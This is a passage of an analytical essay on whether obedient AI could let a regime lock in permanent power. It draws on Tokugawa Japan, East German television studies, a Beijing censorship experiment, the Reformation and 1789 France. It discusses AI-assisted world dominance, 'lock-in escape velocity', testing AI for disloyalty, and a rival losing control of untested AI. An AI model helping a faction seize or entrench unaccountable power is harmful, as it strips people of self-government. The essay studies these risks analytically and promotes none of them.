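Obedient machines stationed in the subject towns might have kept those towns from changing sides. But the warriors in the capital were already fully loyal. They lost because they had no steel, horses or cannon, because smallpox had killed many of them, and because their neighbours hated them.

Japan kept foreigners out for much longer under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed it from 1603. In the 1630s they banned Japanese people from travelling abroad and expelled the Portuguese, and afterwards they let Europeans trade only through a small Dutch post at Nagasaki. Japan also stopped improving its guns in this period. *AGI and Lock-in* repeats Jared Diamond's account that the country almost completely gave them up, but the historian David Howell has shown that farmers kept many to protect their crops from animals.

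In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. He returned the next year with a larger fleet, and the shogunate signed a treaty. It also began to buy and make modern weapons, but its concessions had made it look weak. In 1868 an alliance led by two regional domains, which had also bought Western rifles, overthrew the shogunate in the emperor's name. Many of the victors had wanted to expel the foreigners, but once in power they copied them, creating a conscript army and abolishing the privileges of the samurai. Japan stayed independent, but the old regime and much of its social doctrine were gone.

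Isolation can preserve a regime because its subjects have nothing better to compare it with, and because its ruler can ban a disruptive invention without worrying that a neighbour will use it. But the lack of competition also lets the country fall behind. If an isolated country's military strength stays constant while that of an equally strong rival grows by 1 percent a year, the rival will be about eight times as strong after 214 years, the time between Japan's expulsion of the Portuguese and Perry's arrival.

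The shogunate knew about the danger. Dutch merchants regularly reported to it on world affairs. It knew that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–1842, and the Dutch warned it in 1852 that Perry was coming. AI officials might have sent better reports, but the shogunate's main difficulty was that it could not modernise the country quickly without upsetting the order it was trying to protect.

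### Caplan's dilemma

In *What the Future Holds*, Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarian states have to let possible future leaders study foreign rivals to avoid falling dangerously behind, but that this exposure to foreign influences may destroy their faith in the system. Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost their faith partly because people in freer countries were so obviously richer and happier.

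Alexander Yakovlev seems to fit this account. He spent a year at Columbia University in the late 1950s and ten years as Soviet ambassador to Canada, and then became one of the main designers of glasnost. But he kept writing hostile books about the United States long after he left Columbia, and he had also seen plenty of the Soviet system's failures at home, so it is hard to know how much his time abroad changed him.

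Researchers can't test Caplan's claim directly on leaders, because there are too few of them and their reasons are too mixed. They have instead tested whether foreign media change the views of larger groups, mostly young people.

### Western television in East Germany

West German television reached most of East Germany, but hills and distance kept it out of most of the Dresden district. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used this difference to measure how the broadcasts affected people's loyalty. An East German institute had surveyed 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, in the winter of 1988–89, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell. It used unmarked questionnaires and collected them in a sealed urn, so people had some reason to answer honestly. In the Dresden district, 64 percent said they never watched West German television, compared with 2 percent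 elsewhere.

Kern and Hainmueller compared Dresden with the other districts and adjusted for the people in Dresden who managed to watch. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would have been misleading, because people who already disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. Living outside Dresden raised the share who watched by about 67 percentage points. If people outside Dresden were 0.14 points more attached to East Germany on a four-point scale, the effect of watching would be 0.14 divided by 0.67, or about 0.21 points.

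Watching West German television made East Germans more likely to say they believed in Marxism-Leninism, felt attached to East Germany and agreed with how the government used its power. Support was 11 to 15 percent higher on these three questions, whereas most scholars had expected it to be lower.

The most likely reason is that people watched for fun. Viewers rated their satisfaction with their leisure about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale. They also seemed slightly less attached to West Germany, perhaps because its television showed crime and unemployment, though that result could be due to chance.

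Applications to emigrate followed the same pattern. From 1985 to 1988, counties in the Dresden district without West German television had 6.03 new applications a year per 1,000 residents, compared with 2.82 in counties with at least some reception. When the authorities ordered residents of the town of Weissenberg to remove an illegal satellite dish, the mayor and local party officials objected that people had become more content and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. In 1961 communist youth squads had torn down aerials that pointed west, but in August 1988 the Politburo made private satellite dishes almost completely legal.

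Friehe, Müller and Neumeier (2020), in *Media's role in the making of a democrat*, also used differences in reception, but found that East Germans with access to Western television were less loyal to the regime. After reunification, extremist parties won fewer votes in places that had received it. Nobody has yet explained why the two studies disagree about loyalty. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern mapped 2,734 protests during the revolution, between September 1989 and March 1990, and found that Western television made protests neither more nor less likely (Good Authority, *How did West German TV affect East German protests?*, 2015).

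None of these studies compares people who knew about the West with people who did not. Someone in Dresden could still listen to Western radio, and might have relatives in West Germany who sent coffee. The studies therefore show that television added little to the danger to the regime, or even reduced it, in a country where everyone already knew that West Germans were richer. West Germany also mattered because it gave East Germans somewhere to go. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, tens of thousands of them left, and their departure helped start the protests.

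### Uncensored news in Beijing

China blocks many foreign news sites. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested what happens when people who have grown up with censorship suddenly get round it. They recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing who were not already using software to get past the censors, and gave some of them, chosen at random, such software free for 18 months. During the first four months, they also encouraged some of the students with the software to read foreign news, first through newsletters and later by paying them $2.50 each time they answered a quiz question whose answer was on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

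Free access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half the students never used the software, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked news sites. They do not seem to have been afraid, since many used it to look at pornography even though they knew the researchers were recording which sites they visited.

Students who had been paid as encouragement spent 435 percent more time on foreign news sites even after the payments stopped. In May 2016, on the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, they spent about nine minutes on the *New York Times* site, while students with access alone spent about two, according to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019). Chen and Yang think most students had underestimated how useful foreign news would be.

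Reading it changed their views. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a research centre at Stanford, reports that these students trusted the Chinese government 21.3 percent less than students without access did, and were 64 percent more likely to plan to study abroad. Across all the outcomes Chen and Yang measured, the median student in this group moved from the 47th to the 55th percentile. This modest shift is similar in size to the effect of China's revised school textbooks, but in the opposite direction.

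The news did not spread far. If a student knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Chen and Yang calculated that the censorship would survive even if the government gave far more students free access, as long as nobody encouraged them to use it. If every student received both access and encouragement, nearly all of them would become informed.

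This suggests that a regime has less to fear from ordinary citizens than Caplan's argument might imply, because most of them won't seek out foreign political ideas. But the officials Caplan worries about can't avoid them. If a ministry sends a young economist abroad to study banking, she has to read the foreign press and talk to foreign bankers every day. She is in much the same position as the students Chen and Yang paid to read the news.

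Judging by the students' plans, some of the people who lose their faith will also leave the country. This keeps sceptics out of the party's leadership, but the country loses some of the people it most needs to compete.

### The printing press and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 sixty of Europe's hundred largest cities had a press. The Catholic Church, one of the printers' best early customers, ordered prayer books, propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and indulgences, which were certificates promising relief from punishment for sin. Martin Luther attacked indulgences in 1517, and between then and 1520 his publications sold more than 300,000 copies.

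Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested whether the press helped to spread the Reformation. Cities with presses were more likely to become Protestant, but they may also have been richer, more literate or more independent to begin with. Rubin therefore used each city's distance from Mainz. Printers spread outwards from there in a fairly regular way, and he argued that being close to Mainz should not in itself make a city Protestant. On this basis, he estimated how much a press by 1500 raised the chance that a city was Protestant:

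| Year | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1530 | 52.1 |
| 1560 | 43.6 |
| 1600 | 28.7 |

The effect shrank as presses reached more places and as politics began to decide which cities stayed Protestant. The estimate also depends on the assumption that distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing. That may be wrong, because cities near Mainz were mostly German and the Reformation began in Germany. Many of these cities also had weak overlords, who could not easily stop a city council from appointing a Protestant preacher. The true effect may therefore be smaller, but it would have to be much smaller for printing not to have mattered.

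The church lost these cities partly through its own officials. Most of the early reformers already held posts in the church and could preach Luther's message from the pulpit. Obedient AI in those pulpits would have kept to the official teaching. But it could not have stopped a merchant from reading a pamphlet at home, or a prince from realizing that he could take the monasteries' land.

A future ruler might face the same problem with AI. The students in Chen and Yang's study ignored foreign news because they had to look for it. A foreign chatbot could give them that news while helping with their homework, and a smuggled copy running on a home computer would be much harder to block than a website. The ruler's own AI police could search for such copies, but he would have to know what to tell them to look for.

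### Debts and bad harvests

Debt and a bad harvest can cause a crisis without a foreign enemy or a new idea, although wars often make such crises worse. According to the French treasury's accounts for 1788, spending was 629 million livres and income was 503 million. Payments on the debt, much of it left over from wars against Britain, took 318 million, or about half of spending. Hail and drought then ruined the harvest, and by early 1789 the price of bread in Paris had risen by more than half. The king needed new taxes, but the high courts would not approve them. He therefore summoned the Estates-General, a national assembly that had not met since 1614, and within months it had taken much of his power.

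AI officials would have collected every tax people owed, and might have bought grain abroad before the shortage began. Forethought expects advanced technology to make almost any flood, drought or epidemic predictable and manageable. Obedient AI would therefore make such crises rarer. But it would not stop a king from fighting wars he could not afford. The French nobility's tax exemptions were also legal, so obedient tax collectors would have respected them until the king dared to abolish them.

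### What AI officials could learn abroad

Obedient AI could solve much of Caplan's dilemma. A ministry could have an AI system read everything that foreign engineers and economists publish and write a plan, then reset the system to its earlier state. Ministers would not have to send their children to study abroad, where they might come to prefer the foreign way of life. If the AI system developed that preference, the reset would remove it.

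This works well for learning how to make a better battery, but less well when a foreign method succeeds because of something the regime's doctrine forbids. Suppose an AI analyst finds that a rival makes better computer chips because inefficient firms there go bankrupt and engineers openly discuss their mistakes. A communist ruler can copy the chip, but next year's will be better, and to match it he may have to allow private firms and free discussion. The analyst will keep no memory of what it studied abroad, but the ruler will have learned about the forbidden methods from its report. Similarly, after 1868, Japan's new leaders found that a modern army needed conscripts, and a conscript army left no special place for the samurai.

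AI might give a ruler another way to keep his doctrine without weakening his country, by doing the work of the market or open debate. For example, it might plan an economy much better than Soviet officials did, since it would not falsify harvest figures. Nobody knows whether AI could do this work as well as the institutions it replaced, and a rival could use the same AI together with those institutions.

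### Rivals with AI of their own

A ruler who wants nothing to change will test each new AI model for a long time, because it might be disloyal. If the best models double in ability every year and he tests each one for two years, he will always be using systems a quarter as capable as those of a rival who does no testing. The rival might lose control of its untested AI, but the ruler could not count on that happening before the rival attacked.

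*AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason why competition might put less pressure on values than in the past. People work best for goals they believe in, so some ideologies produce better soldiers or scientists than others. Obedient AI would pursue any goal equally well. A theocracy's AI engineers would be as good as a democracy's, so neither country would have to change its beliefs to keep up.

But beliefs can still slow a country's growth. If a theocracy spends so much on temples that its economy grows half a percentage point more slowly each year, a rival that started at the same size will be 2.7 times as large after two centuries. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, worries about this kind of slow selection. His main example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they could support more people on the same land, so they usually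 won fights over it. After thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer, although probably very few people would have chosen that outcome.

### Dominance, defence and treaties

Assadi thinks such competition will continue unless one of three things stops it: a world government, very strong cooperation between states, or a lasting advantage of defence over attack. He does not say how likely each is. If each had a 50% chance of happening when the others had failed, there would be a one in eight chance that none of them happened.

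**World dominance** would remove the most causes of decay. It would end invasion and unfavourable comparisons with foreign countries, which is why Caplan thinks that any movement towards world government is the greatest political danger. Lukas Finnveden and his co-authors argue that a dominant institution with loyal AI would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival institution of similar strength, or leaving to settle other parts of space. It would not need to control everything people did. Its large lead would also let it survive most new inventions, because no weak group could gain enough from one to overtake it.

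80,000 Hours considers it unlikely that a single totalitarian power will dominate the world, but William MacAskill, in the Forethought essay, expects one country or alliance to become far stronger than all the others if AI begins to speed up its own development. Suppose two countries follow the same path one year apart. If both double their strength every year, the leader will always be twice as strong. But if strength doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second and grows sixteenfold in the third, the leader's advantage will grow from 2 to 4 to 16. The outcome depends on whether growth accelerates this sharply, and whether the second country can steal the leader's methods or threaten war before the gap becomes too wide.

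**An advantage of defence over attack** would let a regime survive without ruling anyone else. North Korea is much poorer and less advanced than its enemies, but invading it would be extremely dangerous because it has nuclear weapons and a powerful neighbour that does not want it to collapse. MacAskill points out that earlier defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, lasted only until someone invented a way to overcome them. He thinks one might become permanent once nothing important was left to invent, especially between star systems, where the distances could make attack very hard.

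But a strong defence does not keep out ideas. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads on the day it dissolved.

MacAskill suggests that two countries could also make a **treaty** and build their military and police AI to obey it as well as their own governments. Neither country could then break the treaty, and each could keep its own ideology without fearing the other. They would first need a way to inspect each other's systems and confirm that none had secret orders. But letting foreign inspectors do this would help a ruler's enemies work out how to attack him.

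### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could make its rule permanent in stages. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for only ten years. They use those years to make another 20 likely, then use the 20 to obtain 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". They might replace the army with machines in the first decade, then ban rival AI or find a way to stop ageing in the next period. The decisive moment could therefore come long before anyone had the technology for permanent rule.

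The idea depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Suppose the leaders have a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first ten years, 5 percent in the next 20, 2.5 percent in the next 40, and so on, with the risk halving each time the period doubles. Their chance of never losing power is then about 81 percent. If the risk stays at 10 percent in every period, they will eventually lose power, but they have a 35 percent chance of surviving the first ten periods, which total more than 10,000 years. In both cases, the risk per year has to fall by about half or more from each period to the next.

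MacAskill thinks leaders would have strong reasons to try. Rapid technological change would bring dangers such as cheap biological weapons, and measures like mass surveillance would protect the public as well as the government. Leaders who expected to live indefinitely would also gain far more from staying in power than those who expected to die at eighty. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that leaders unsure of their values could first make society stable in other ways, and decide later what to make permanent.

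The Tokugawa shoguns ruled Japan securely for more than two centuries, but that did not keep them in power for a third. They mostly used the time to keep the country as it was, and felt little need to prepare for enemies who had not yet arrived. AI planners would not grow complacent in the same way unless their controller stopped listening to them. But a regime with rivals cannot make itself safe by its own efforts alone, because its risk also depends on what those rivals invent.

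MacAskill expects the pressure to ease once people have discovered nearly everything there is to discover. Assadi thinks it might increase instead. Technology now changes so fast that a wasteful custom may disappear or become harmless before it leads to a country losing its independence. If technology stood still, rivals would have thousands of years to find the most efficient way of using it, and a country that refused to adopt that way would slowly fall behind. Assadi also suspects that the wealth that lets countries keep inefficient customs today may be temporary. If growth eventually stops while populations keep rising, people could end up close to subsistence again, with little to spare for their ideals. A world government could prevent this by limiting population and banning the most ruthless competition. Without one, a regime would need defences that could hold off much larger neighbours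 for as long as it wanted to last.
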